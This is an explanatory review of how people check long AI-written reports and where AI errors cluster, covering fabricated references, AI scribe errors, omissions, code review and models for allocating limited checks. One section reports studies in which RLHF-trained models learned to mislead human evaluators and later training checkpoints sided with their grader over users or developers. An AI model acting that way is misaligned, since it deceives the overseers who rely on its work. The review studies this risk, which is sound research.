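Surveys give a similar impression. They asked different questions, but neither AI users nor peer reviewers reported checking much. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one in three users said they verified AI-generated content. In another, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking it. Xu and colleagues surveyed peer reviewers, few of whom said they checked references carefully.

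These habits vary with how citations are displayed. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), 372 people wrote essays with help from a chatbot that displayed its citations in one of several layouts. Participants hovered over the source cards an average of 33 times when the citations appeared in a sidebar and 26 times when they appeared in a footer, well above the averages for layouts that hid the details until the user asked for them. The chatbot displayed about 26 citations per participant, so the sidebar group averaged more than one hover per citation, although some hovers were probably repeats or accidents. A hover also doesn't mean that the participant opened the source and read it.

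Eye-tracking might show what people read even when they don't click on anything. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) describes a study in which readers' eyes rested longer on AI-generated text than on human-written text. The researchers took this as a sign that the AI-generated text was harder to process, though it could also mean that readers paid closer attention to it. In another study, readers did barely better than chance at telling which news articles an AI system had written. There don't seem to be any published eye-tracking studies or interaction logs of people reviewing long AI-written reports.

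### Signs of closer checking

Clinicians seem more sceptical at work than in Biro's experiment. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used before sending them. A clinician who ignores a draft can't pass on its errors, so an experiment in which every message comes with a draft may overstate how many errors reach patients.

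Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* also reports that AI drafts needed a lot of editing. Researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors and compared AI-generated replies with what doctors write. The AI replies were often too long and included irrelevant or inaccurate details. One doctor on the team said that colleagues saved about a quarter of their time on shorter messages, but that longer drafts could contain mistakes. The team hasn't yet measured how long doctors spend editing, and Biro's physicians showed that people can edit a message without removing the worst part.

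Review of speech-recognition notes works much better. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians reviewing notes they dictated can remember what they said, which someone reading an AI-written literature review cannot do. The errors were also common enough that reviewers had good reason to expect them.

Programmers reviewing AI-written code leave a public record of their comments. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular projects on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only 16%. This looks like serious neglect, but the gap mostly disappears when the comparison covers only projects that had both AI-written and human-written pull requests:

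| Projects with both kinds | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Had any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| A person took part in the review | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Only people reviewed it | 6% | 17% |
| Human review comments per 100 pull requests | 43 | 74 |

The last row leaves out messages that people wrote to operate software, such as an instruction to an AI agent to fix something. Such messages made up 26% of human comments on AI-written code and under 2% of those on human-written code. People were about equally likely to take part in either kind of review, but they commented less on the substance of AI-written changes. This comparison is still rough because the count includes remarks such as "thanks", maintainers can approve code without commenting, and the team didn't adjust for the size or complexity of the changes.

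Other researchers found more review activity around AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five coding agents received more comments than pull requests from humans. Some of those comments may have come from AI reviewers, which wrote 72% of the comments on AI-written changes in the mixed projects that Duma and colleagues studied. The extra rounds could also mean that the code had more problems, rather than that people searched harder for them.

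*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), however, cites a comparison by Khelifi and colleagues in which people intervened in a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than human-written ones. The median pull request had no comments on specific lines, whether AI or a person wrote it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* notes that studies using the same dataset reach opposite conclusions about review effort, depending on which agents and projects they include. We can't conclude from this research whether people generally review AI-written code more or less carefully than human-written code.

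It also doesn't show which parts of a long AI-written change people skip. The experiments and project histories described earlier, which suggest that later files get less attention, weren't specifically about AI-written code. In an earlier survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64% of 1,355 developers worried that alphabetical file order might make them miss bugs. This suggests that programmers recognise the general problem, although most participants in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment thought it hadn't affected them.

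### Instruction files

Agent instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, may be the closest thing in software to a neglected appendix. They contain instructions in ordinary prose for how coding agents should behave in a project. Automated tests can often catch broken code, but they can't show whether an instruction is true or necessary, so the project depends on reviewers to check this.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 pull requests that added or changed instruction files. Of these, 69% also changed other files, typically four. The team coded the comments by hand without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them, and found the following:

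- In 721 pull requests, no reviewer left a usable comment.
- In 949, reviewers commented on other parts of the change but not on the instruction file.
- In 408, they commented on the instruction file without raising any concern about it.
- In 792 (27.6%), at least one comment raised a genuine concern about the instruction file.

The second group would count as reviewed in most studies. Even among the 882 pull requests with only human reviewers, just 411 (47%) had a comment on the instruction file. The true share is probably lower, because the team included only pull requests that had at least one comment from someone other than the author. But some reviewers may have read the file and found nothing wrong.

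This is good evidence that people can review a change and pass over an important file in it, as peer reviewers often do with supplements. Only about a third of the pull requests were openly AI-written or AI-assisted, so it isn't evidence that AI authorship causes the neglect.

Human and AI reviewers who did comment on the files raised different concerns:

| Concern | Share of human comments | Share of AI comments |
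|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The content is out of date | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| It refers to something that never existed | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| It conflicts with another rule or file | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Spelling, formatting or structure | 2.8% | 19.0% |

People most often pointed out that something was missing, much as peer reviewers ask for missing literature more than they question the references already cited. Knowing the project probably helped them notice omissions. But we only have shares of the comments people made, so we can't calculate how many omissions they overlooked. About 19% of human comments simply approved the change, while 40% of AI comments summarised it without evaluating it.

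### Trusting a drafter that is usually right

People tend to check an automated aid less when it rarely makes mistakes, which psychologists call *automation complacency*. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study may have become less vigilant in this way because most of the drafts were fine. They couldn't test this, because they didn't vary the number of faulty drafts.

Reassuring explanations can have a similar effect. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants used different kinds of supporting information to judge whether AI-generated answers were correct. Those who received an explanation from a language model accepted more answers and caught fewer of the wrong ones. They also placed more trust in the AI system that had written the answers, though they didn't report trusting the explanation more than the source document.

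Checking a reliable drafter less can be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which a full check of a financial brief takes 27 minutes and letting an error through costs ten hours, or 600 minutes. The full check is worthwhile only if

chance of an error × 600 minutes > 27 minutes

which means a chance above 4.5%. If only 2% of briefs contain an error, skipping the check costs an average of 12 minutes per brief and saves 27. The paper tested this reasoning on an AI reviewer, which did check more lines as the stated error rate rose, but that says nothing directly about people.

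Whether a full check is worthwhile depends heavily on how much time an error would waste. If an error would waste 100 hours instead of ten, a full check saves time on average whenever the chance of an error exceeds 0.45%. The person approving a report may underestimate the wasted time because much of it is other people's.

Another problem with long documents is that reviewers learn how reliable a drafter is mainly from the parts they check. In the invented report at the start, 2% of the claims in the summary were wrong, compared with 10% of those in the references. A reviewer who checked only the summary and assumed the references were just as accurate would underestimate their error rate by a factor of five, and wouldn't discover the mistake. It's plausible that reviewers reason this way, but none of these experiments tested it.

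### Missing errors because they are rare

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In the classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This *low-prevalence effect* also occurs among trained radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

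*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say there was no target, but their ability to distinguish targets from other objects didn't measurably change. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, and because the researchers had to leave out more than half of the eligible comparisons for lack of data.

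One leading explanation is that people who expect few targets demand more evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner. In document review, demanding more evidence would lower *r*, the chance that a check exposes an error, and stopping sooner would lower *a*, the checking rate. Complacency would mainly lower *a*. Stopping sooner is probably the bigger risk for fabricated references, because they are easy to recognise once someone looks them up.

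The effect may be weaker in document review than in the laboratory, because people who approve reports rarely find out which errors they missed. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, and in some recent experiments the bias didn't appear without that feedback.

But feedback isn't always necessary. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. The students got no feedback during the main task, but they knew how common cancerous cells were in each block. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. A reviewer who believes that an AI system almost never makes mistakes could be in a similar position.

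The error rate people experience may affect their checking more than the rate they are told to expect. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* describes an experiment by Lau and Huang, who told participants that targets would be either frequent or rare, regardless of how often they actually appeared. The participants' error rates followed the true frequency, though they may not have believed the instructions. A later study found that both expectations and experience had an effect. If experience matters more, a general warning that AI systems make mistakes may have little effect on a reviewer who has just read 50 accurate pages.

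Epping and colleagues also found that taking a majority vote among several students increased the share of cancerous cells missed at the 10% rate, because most students were wrong about those cells. Document review doesn't have to work by majority vote, since one person who finds an error can report it. If three reviewers each missed 51.1% of the errors independently, 13% of the errors would be missed by all three. That share would be higher if the reviewers tended to overlook the same errors.

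A strong low-prevalence effect could make reviewers catch a smaller share of a very reliable AI system's errors, but they may still approve fewer errors overall. With Wolfe's figures, people looking at 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets at the higher target rate and three of ten at the lower rate.

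## Where do the errors in long AI-written documents lie?

In the invented report at the start, the references and the appendix held 64% of the escaped errors, partly because they were assumed to have the highest error rates. Measurements of real AI-written text support that assumption for references that a model writes from memory, but not for the sections of a research paper, and nobody seems to have tested it for appendices.

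### References

To measure how often AI systems invent references before anyone has reviewed them, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it without searching the web. The 24,518 responses broke down as follows:

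- 55.4% named a work that the team couldn't find in any of four indexes.
- 12.0% had a real title, but no identifier that led to the paper.
- 30.9% named a real paper and gave a working identifier.
- In 1.7%, the model declined to answer.

Only 14.9% of responses were right in every field the team checked. That average includes some old and very small models, but the five models released in 2026 still invented 35.3% of their references and got 31.8% completely right. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention (10.2%), mainly because it declined 52.1% of the requests. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of the references. The test may have been harder than ordinary writing, since 50 of the 69 passages had been published with a fabricated reference and some may have had no suitable real reference.

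When a model found a real paper, it usually got the journal (97.1%) and the year (95.8%) right, but the author list was correct only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model had typically named the right first author and invented the others. A reviewer who checked only the first author, journal and year would miss the error. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) also tested references written from memory, this time to computer science papers, and authors were again the least accurate field for every model.

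Web search changes the pattern of citation errors. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for the full bibliographic entries. The models invented 1.8% of the details, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Issue numbers (72.0% correct), DOIs (75.5%) and page numbers (77.5%) had the lowest accuracy, often because the models left them out. About 80% of entries had every author's surname right.

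The models got 92.7% of the citation details right for famous older papers, but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Page-number accuracy fell from 93.2% to 41.4%. A reviewer with time for only a few references might therefore start with the newest ones, though most of these mistakes are errors in citing papers that exist.

### Sections of a research paper

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, compared AI-written papers section by section. They condensed 51 recent AI research papers into overviews of about 460 words. They then gave a coding agent each overview, with the original tables, figures and reference list, and asked it to write the paper again. An AI checker looked for claims that contradicted the original. The team checked 97 of the serious contradictions by hand and found that 96% were real errors.

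The table gives the average number of serious errors per paper for the newer model tested with each agent:

| Section | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Introduction | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Related work | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Methods | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| Benchmark construction | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Experiments | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Total | 3.0 | 10.4 |

In all five setups the team tested, the methods and experiments sections together contained 71% to 84% of the errors. Most of the referees' comments in Qin and Zhang's study were also about methods and results. If that holds more widely, many of the errors in AI-written papers are in places where reviewers already look.

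The counts in this comparison don't account for section length, and methods and experiments tend to be long. The checker also compared each claim only with the original paper. If an agent misdescribed someone else's work without contradicting that paper, the checker would have treated the claim as neutral. The counts for introductions and related work therefore probably leave out many quotation errors, which are the errors we would most expect there.

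The agents seem to have made mistakes mainly where they lacked information. The overviews summarised each paper's motivation and main results, which is most of what an abstract needs, but left out many details of the methods. When the team gave Claude Code overviews of about 1,500 words for 12 of the papers, serious errors fell from 9.8 per paper to 2.3. Agents that had the real reference list rarely cited anything outside it. Codex never did, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did so about once in every five papers. Errors in a reference list depend more on whether the model had the real references than on the list's position at the end of the document.

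### Appendices

Alex Cui of GPTZero has said the company will examine appendices next. He believes they are more likely to contain hallucinations because people read them less often, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. This is conjecture, and neglect can explain why errors survive in appendices but not why AI systems would make more of them there. Miyai and colleagues didn't score appendices.

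*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a test. It used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in 2,500 published papers on AI, and flagged an average of 4.7 per paper. People confirmed 83% of a sample of the flags, but GPT-5 found only 60% of the errors that the team planted, so the true number is probably higher.

The team also ran the checker on only the first ten pages of the NeurIPS papers, which leaves out the appendices, and the number of mistakes still rose over the years. This analysis was meant to show that longer appendices didn't explain the rise. Comparing error rates between the main text and the appendices would require the number of errors per page, or preferably per checkable claim, in each. The papers also date from 2018 to 2025, so people wrote many of them without AI.

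Some of the mistakes in appendices were serious. In one paper from ICLR 2020, a faulty step in an appendix proof invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. Readers could have gone through the main text carefully and missed the error, because it showed only the theorems, which looked fine.

### Numbers and citations in the main text

An AI system can report a real number in the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) compared numbers in papers written by AI research agents with the agents' own files. Of the 53 unsupported numbers in the samples, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. That share falls to 81% after adjusting for how the researchers chose the samples. A reviewer who searched the files for such a number would find it, but would catch the error only by also checking what the number measures.

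Deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports with links to their sources, have a similar weakness in their citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that the links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but the pages often didn't support the claims. More searching made the claims less accurate without making the links look any worse.

Estimates of how often sources fail to support the text vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which 78% to 94% of citations supported their claims, depending on the system. In *DeepTRACE* (2025), 12.5% of the statements from GPT-5's deep research mode were unsupported, compared with 23% to 47% for the search engines You.com and Perplexity. Baethge and Jergas estimated that 16.9% of quotations in medical journals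 were wrong. The standards differ too much to say whether people or AI systems do better, but reviewers clearly can't assume that the main text of an AI-written report is accurate.

None of these tests shows which part of a report has the most errors. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) instead traced errors to the step that introduced them, in three open-source systems where several AI agents search, take notes and write. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences. In one system, AI-Q, summaries that covered all the documents from a search had mistakes in 62.0% of sampled sentences. Mistakes included missing citations as well as false statements, and the agents used different models, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the number of documents. Still, a sentence that combines several sources probably deserves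 more suspicion than one that summarises a single source.

In the AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in the final report came from the agent that assembled it. About 31% of that agent's errors were hallucinations. In the rest, the system had found supporting material, but the sentence relied on uncited notes or lacked the right citation. A reviewer can't easily tell the two kinds of error apart, because in both the cited page doesn't support the sentence.

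Errors can also appear in passages that a reviewer has already approved. When research agents were asked to revise their reports in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), OpenAI's agent lost an average of seven supported claims and 11 citations. If a reviewer checks a draft and then asks for changes, those checks may no longer apply to the new version.

### Routine entries in clinical notes

Many documents have entries that a writer must fill in every time, such as a name, a date or the result of a standard examination. AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the note for a clinician to sign, seem to make many of their errors in such entries.

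Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and got 565 notes. Some of the consultations were recordings with actors as patients, and the team wrote others itself. An AI model proposed possible errors, and a panel of AI models then tried to refute the more important ones. The panel upheld 618 findings, and 177 notes (31.3%) had at least one. These were the five largest groups:

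| Type of error | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medication | 111 | The patient's answer was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | A man called John Smith became a 32-year-old woman |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | The clinician suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave only the advice |
| Invented calendar date | 44 | "Yesterday" became a specific date in August 2026 |
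| Examination that didn't happen | 42 | After a telephone consultation, the note described an examination of a rash |

In the telephone example, the clinician had said aloud that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The scribe wrote an examination section anyway. Findings of this type came from ten consultations. We can't calculate a rate, because the team didn't know how many of the other consultations were remote. The 42 findings represent only about 13 separate errors, because different searches often found the same one. All 618 findings represent roughly 265 separate errors.

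In most of these groups, the scribe put something specific in a standard entry that it should have left blank. A clinic's own records would normally supply the patient's name and sex, but these scribes had no access to such records. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The team didn't count how often the scribes correctly left an unknown entry blank, so the study can't show that routine entries have a higher error rate than the rest of the note.

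The 31.3% also depends heavily on how strict the checkers were. On a sample of 115 notes, the panel found errors in 27.8%, but one of its models found errors in 96.5% when told to flag anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Two clinicians reviewed samples of the findings and agreed with 20 of 21 and 12 of 12. They also thought all 13 rejected candidates they saw were real errors, so the panel's count is probably too low.

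We don't know whether AI scribes make more errors than clinicians, because the study had no clinician-written notes for comparison. It also didn't measure which errors a clinician would catch before signing. Fox and colleagues suspect that an invented date is easy to miss because it makes the note look careful.

### Omissions

Human audits of AI-written clinical notes find that most errors are omissions. Fox and colleagues compare several of these audits. Biro and colleagues found that omissions made up 54% of the errors for one product and 83% for another. The share was 76% in an audit by Anderson and colleagues and 86% in one by Kernberg and colleagues.

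Checking the claims in a note can't reveal what it omits, so if omissions make up 76% of the errors, even a perfect check of every claim will find only the other 24%. To find the omissions, the reviewer has to start from the consultation and ask what the note should contain.

In the scribe census, only 23% of the findings were omissions, but this probably reflects the panel's standards more than the scribes. The panel upheld 6.1% of the proposed omissions and 24.6% of the proposed fabrications. If it had upheld both at the same rate, omissions would have been the largest category. Whether a missing fact matters is a judgement call, so a panel told to refute whatever it reasonably can will reject many omissions. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the panel had rejected a quarter because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, although a clinician who looked for an allergy in the allergy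 section might still have missed it.

The results look more consistent if we count notes with errors instead of individual errors. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in a pilot where physicians evaluated their own AI-drafted notes.

People leave things out too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* used AI models to compare clinicians' own notes with transcripts of the consultations. In one collection of 53 notes, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. Someone can compare a clinical note with the conversation it condenses, but a policy report has no transcript, and there don't seem to be similar figures for what long AI-written reports leave out.

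### Early and late text

Code reviewers in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment found fewer bugs in the last file than in the first. If AI systems make more mistakes towards the end of a text, more of the errors would fall where reviewers are least attentive.

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found that the source often supported the end of a long AI-written summary less well than the beginning. They divided each summary into five equal parts and used software to score how well the source supported each part, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a small Llama model summarised the longest Wikipedia articles in the test, its average score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. Two other models also got worse towards the end, but a Mistral model often had its lowest scores near the beginning. Scores for human-written summaries of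 news articles dipped in the middle and then recovered, so the decline doesn't seem inevitable in summarising.

Some other studies also found that models are more accurate early in an answer. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), models had to give five facts in one answer, and accuracy fell steadily from the first fact to the last. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found a similar decline. Its researchers also edited the earlier part of an answer and let the model continue. Adding errors lowered later accuracy more than correcting errors raised it, which suggests that earlier mistakes lead to later ones.

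Errors might also accumulate because a model uses its most reliable facts first and has only doubtful ones left for the end, as *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) suggests. If so, asking for a longer report than the evidence supports would add errors mainly in the later pages.

However, *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in hallucinations towards the end of outputs, though it charts results only for answers of up to about a dozen claims.

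It's also unclear whether any of this applies to long reports, because these experiments mostly looked at text that a model wrote straight through from beginning to end. One of the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied writes a chapter at a time, and another agent then edits the whole report. The last page may not be the last thing the system wrote, and each chapter could have its own beginning and end. No one seems to have published measurements of accuracy by page in finished AI research reports.

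### Could training move errors into unread parts?

Developers train AI models partly on ratings of their output by people or other AI models. If raters check only a report's summary, they reward accuracy there but not in the appendix. Training could then improve summaries without improving appendices, or even make appendices worse.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the same problem for employees in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In a simple version of their model, an employee divides effort between two tasks, and the employer pays a rate *b* for measured results on each. Leaving out risk and any fixed salary, the employee chooses efforts *t*₁ and *t*₂ to maximise

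*b*₁ × *t*₁ + *b*₂ × *t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂)

where *C* is the cost of the effort to the employee. If the employer can't measure the second task, *b*₂ is zero. If the tasks also compete for the same time or energy, raising *b*₁ draws effort away from the second task. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a flat wage than to reward only what is easy to measure.

For a two-region example, suppose a model has ten units of effort to divide between a summary and an appendix. A region that gets *t* units of effort ends up with 12 ÷ (1 + *t*) errors. A rater checks the whole summary and a random share of the appendix, and deducts one point for each error found. Training then pushes the model towards the division of effort that loses the fewest points:

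| Share of appendix checked | Effort on summary | Effort on appendix | Errors in summary | Errors in appendix | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 8.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| 0% | 10.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 12.0 | 13.1 |

When the rater stops reading the appendix, the summary improves but the total number of errors more than triples. Checking a tenth of the appendix prevents most of that increase. The exact figures depend on an invented formula, but a small chance of being checked can prevent many errors whenever the first bit of effort removes the most errors.

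Real training may not work like this, because a model doesn't necessarily have a fixed amount of effort to divide. If it learns to copy figures correctly in the summary, it may copy them correctly in the appendix too. Rewarding accuracy in the summary would then improve both. We would have to measure which effect is stronger.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge each output. Training made the outputs more convincing but no more often correct. On a reading comprehension task, people accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often. On a programming task, the trained models made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, but some of their wrong programs passed the reviewers' tests. The errors shifted towards ones that reviewers don't look for, but the experiment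 doesn't show errors moving from one part of a document to another. The models are also several generations old.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested whether training makes models favour the grader's wishes over those of users or developers. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. If a model like this also learned that graders skip appendices, it might put less work into them, but the experiment didn't test this.

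No published result seems to show that training moves errors into parts of a document that raters don't read. The risk may also depend on whether the raters are people or AI. An AI grader can easily read a whole appendix, so it needn't skip the parts that people skip. But AI judges are close to chance at detecting missing content, so training with them might do little to reduce omissions.

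## How should a limited number of checks be spread over a document?

In the invented report at the start, the reviewer made 83 checks and caught about 3.4 of the 18.2 expected errors. We again assume that checking a wrong claim always exposes the error. A reviewer who checked 83 of the 300 claims at random would catch 5.0 errors on average. A reviewer who spent all 83 checks on the references and the appendix, where one claim in ten is wrong, would catch 8.3 on average.

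This comparison treats all errors as equally harmful. In practice, a wrong figure in the summary may change a decision, while a wrong figure in the appendix may affect nobody. Suppose that one error in the summary does as much harm as ten errors anywhere else:

| Plan for the 83 checks | Errors caught | Errors caught, counting a summary error as ten |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Random choice from the whole report | 5.0 | 6.0 |
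| References and appendix only | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Whole summary, then references and appendix | 6.7 | 10.3 |

Checking by habit now works better than checking at random, so people who concentrate on the summary aren't necessarily being careless. In this example, habit works better once a summary error counts as much as about eight other errors. The best plan also begins with the summary but differs after that. The habitual reviewer spends 48 of the remaining 65 checks on the main text, where 4% of the claims are wrong, and only five on the references and the appendix.

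### Ranking the checks

Checks also differ in how long they take and how often they work. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time should start with the checks that prevent the most harm per minute:

value per minute = error rate × harm × chance of exposure ÷ minutes per check

*A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes a simpler problem for which search theorists found nearly the same rule. Someone has hidden an object in one of several boxes. The boxes take different amounts of time to search, and a searcher may look in the right box and still miss the object. To find it as quickly as possible on average, the searcher should always choose the box with the highest probability of finding the object per minute of searching.

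Suppose an object has a 30% chance of being in a box that takes ten minutes to search and a 20% chance of being in one that takes two, and that searching the right box always finds it. Starting with the slow box delays a find in the quick box by ten minutes, so the average delay is 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes. Starting with the quick box delays a find in the slow box by two minutes, so the average delay is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 minutes. The quick box should therefore come first, even though the object is less likely to be there.

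A document can contain many errors, and some matter more than others, so the rule for reviewers includes harm as well. Here is the ranking for the invented report, with made-up times and chances of exposure:

| Region | Error rate | Harm | Chance of exposure | Minutes per check | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 10% | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 6.0 |
| Summary | 2% | 10 | 0.9 | 6 | 1.8 |
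| Appendix | 10% | 1 | 0.9 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Tables | 5% | 1 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Main text | 4% | 1 | 0.7 | 6 | 0.3 |

At these speeds, the habitual reviewer's 83 checks take almost seven and a half hours and catch errors equivalent to 5.6 ordinary ones. In the same time, a reviewer who followed the ranking could check all of the references, summary and appendix, plus 21 claims in the tables. These 141 checks would catch errors equivalent to about 14.1 ordinary ones.

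The ranking applies to kinds of check as well as regions. The one-minute check in the table only searches for a reference's title, so it won't catch quotation errors. The order also depends heavily on the assumed error rates. If the error rate for claims in the main text were 16.9%, the pooled rate for quotations in medical journals, the main text would rank above the appendix and the tables. A reviewer who followed this ranking wouldn't check any claims in the main text, and so would never discover that the assumed rate was too low.

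### When each extra minute finds less

So far, the reviewer has worked down a list of claims, and each check in a region has been worth the same as the one before. A reviewer who instead reads through a section looking for errors will usually gain less from each extra minute.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Solomon Lijo describes this kind of checking with a formula from search theory, which Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy's submarine hunts in the Second World War. If a draft contains an error and the reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find it, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

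1 − *e*^(−*V*/κ)

With κ = 5, the reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error in the first five minutes. The next five minutes add 23 percentage points, and the five after that add only nine.

Whether to start checking at all depends on what an error would cost. Suppose an error takes *R* minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it and *c* minutes to deal with if it escapes. If the draft has a probability *q* of containing an error, the first minute of checking finds one with a probability of roughly *q*/κ and then saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if this expected saving is more than the minute it takes, which means

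*q* > κ ÷ (*c* − *R*)

Lijo's example has κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, so the break-even error rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The 4.5% in the earlier example from the same paper is a different threshold, above which a full 27-minute check is better than no check. A shorter check can be worthwhile at lower error rates because the first few minutes are the most productive.

When *q* is above the break-even rate, the best checking time is κ times the natural logarithm of the ratio of *q* to the break-even rate. This is about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain an error, and less than one minute if 1% do. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A more accurate AI system therefore saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the finished drafts more accurate until its error rate falls below the break-even rate, at which point checking is no longer worth the time.

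This result assumes that the reviewer knows the true error rate and wants to minimise total time, including other people's. It also depends on the curve used for how quickly reviewers find errors. When Lijo tried other curves, the share of errors that escaped was no longer constant.

The model also gives the cost of trusting an AI system too much. Suppose a reviewer believes that errors are *m* times rarer than they are, but still does some checking. The reviewer spends κ × ln *m* fewer minutes checking, and *m* times as many errors escape. The net loss is

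κ × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

If κ = 5, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of ten seems to save about 12 minutes per draft, but the total loss is 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Overestimating the rate by the same factor loses only seven minutes per draft. A reviewer who is unsure how reliable a system is should therefore lean towards checking more. This advice is fairly robust, because Lijo proves that for any detection curve, a reviewer who trusts the system too much never checks more or lets fewer errors through than one who judges its reliability correctly.

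### Dividing time between regions

Lijo assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters, but the invented report has about 18, spread over five regions. Koopman's theory also covers searches of several places. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) explains the general idea of putting effort wherever the current rate of return is highest. Searching the best place lowers its return until it matches that of the second best, and the searcher then divides the effort between them.

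Suppose a reviewer has an hour to check the references, which have six expected errors, and the tables, which have three. In both, any given error takes an average of 30 minutes of searching to find. The reviewer starts with the references because errors there can be found twice as fast at first. After about 21 minutes, the reviewer has found, on average, three of the six errors. The references and tables now have the same expected number of errors left, so the reviewer splits the remaining 39 minutes evenly between them.

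| Minutes on references | Minutes on tables | Errors caught, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 30 | 5.7 |
| 40 | 20 | 5.9 |
| 60 | 0 | 5.2 |

The best plan is only slightly better than splitting the checks evenly. When each extra check on a section adds less than the one before, avoiding serious neglect of any section matters much more than getting the proportions exactly right.

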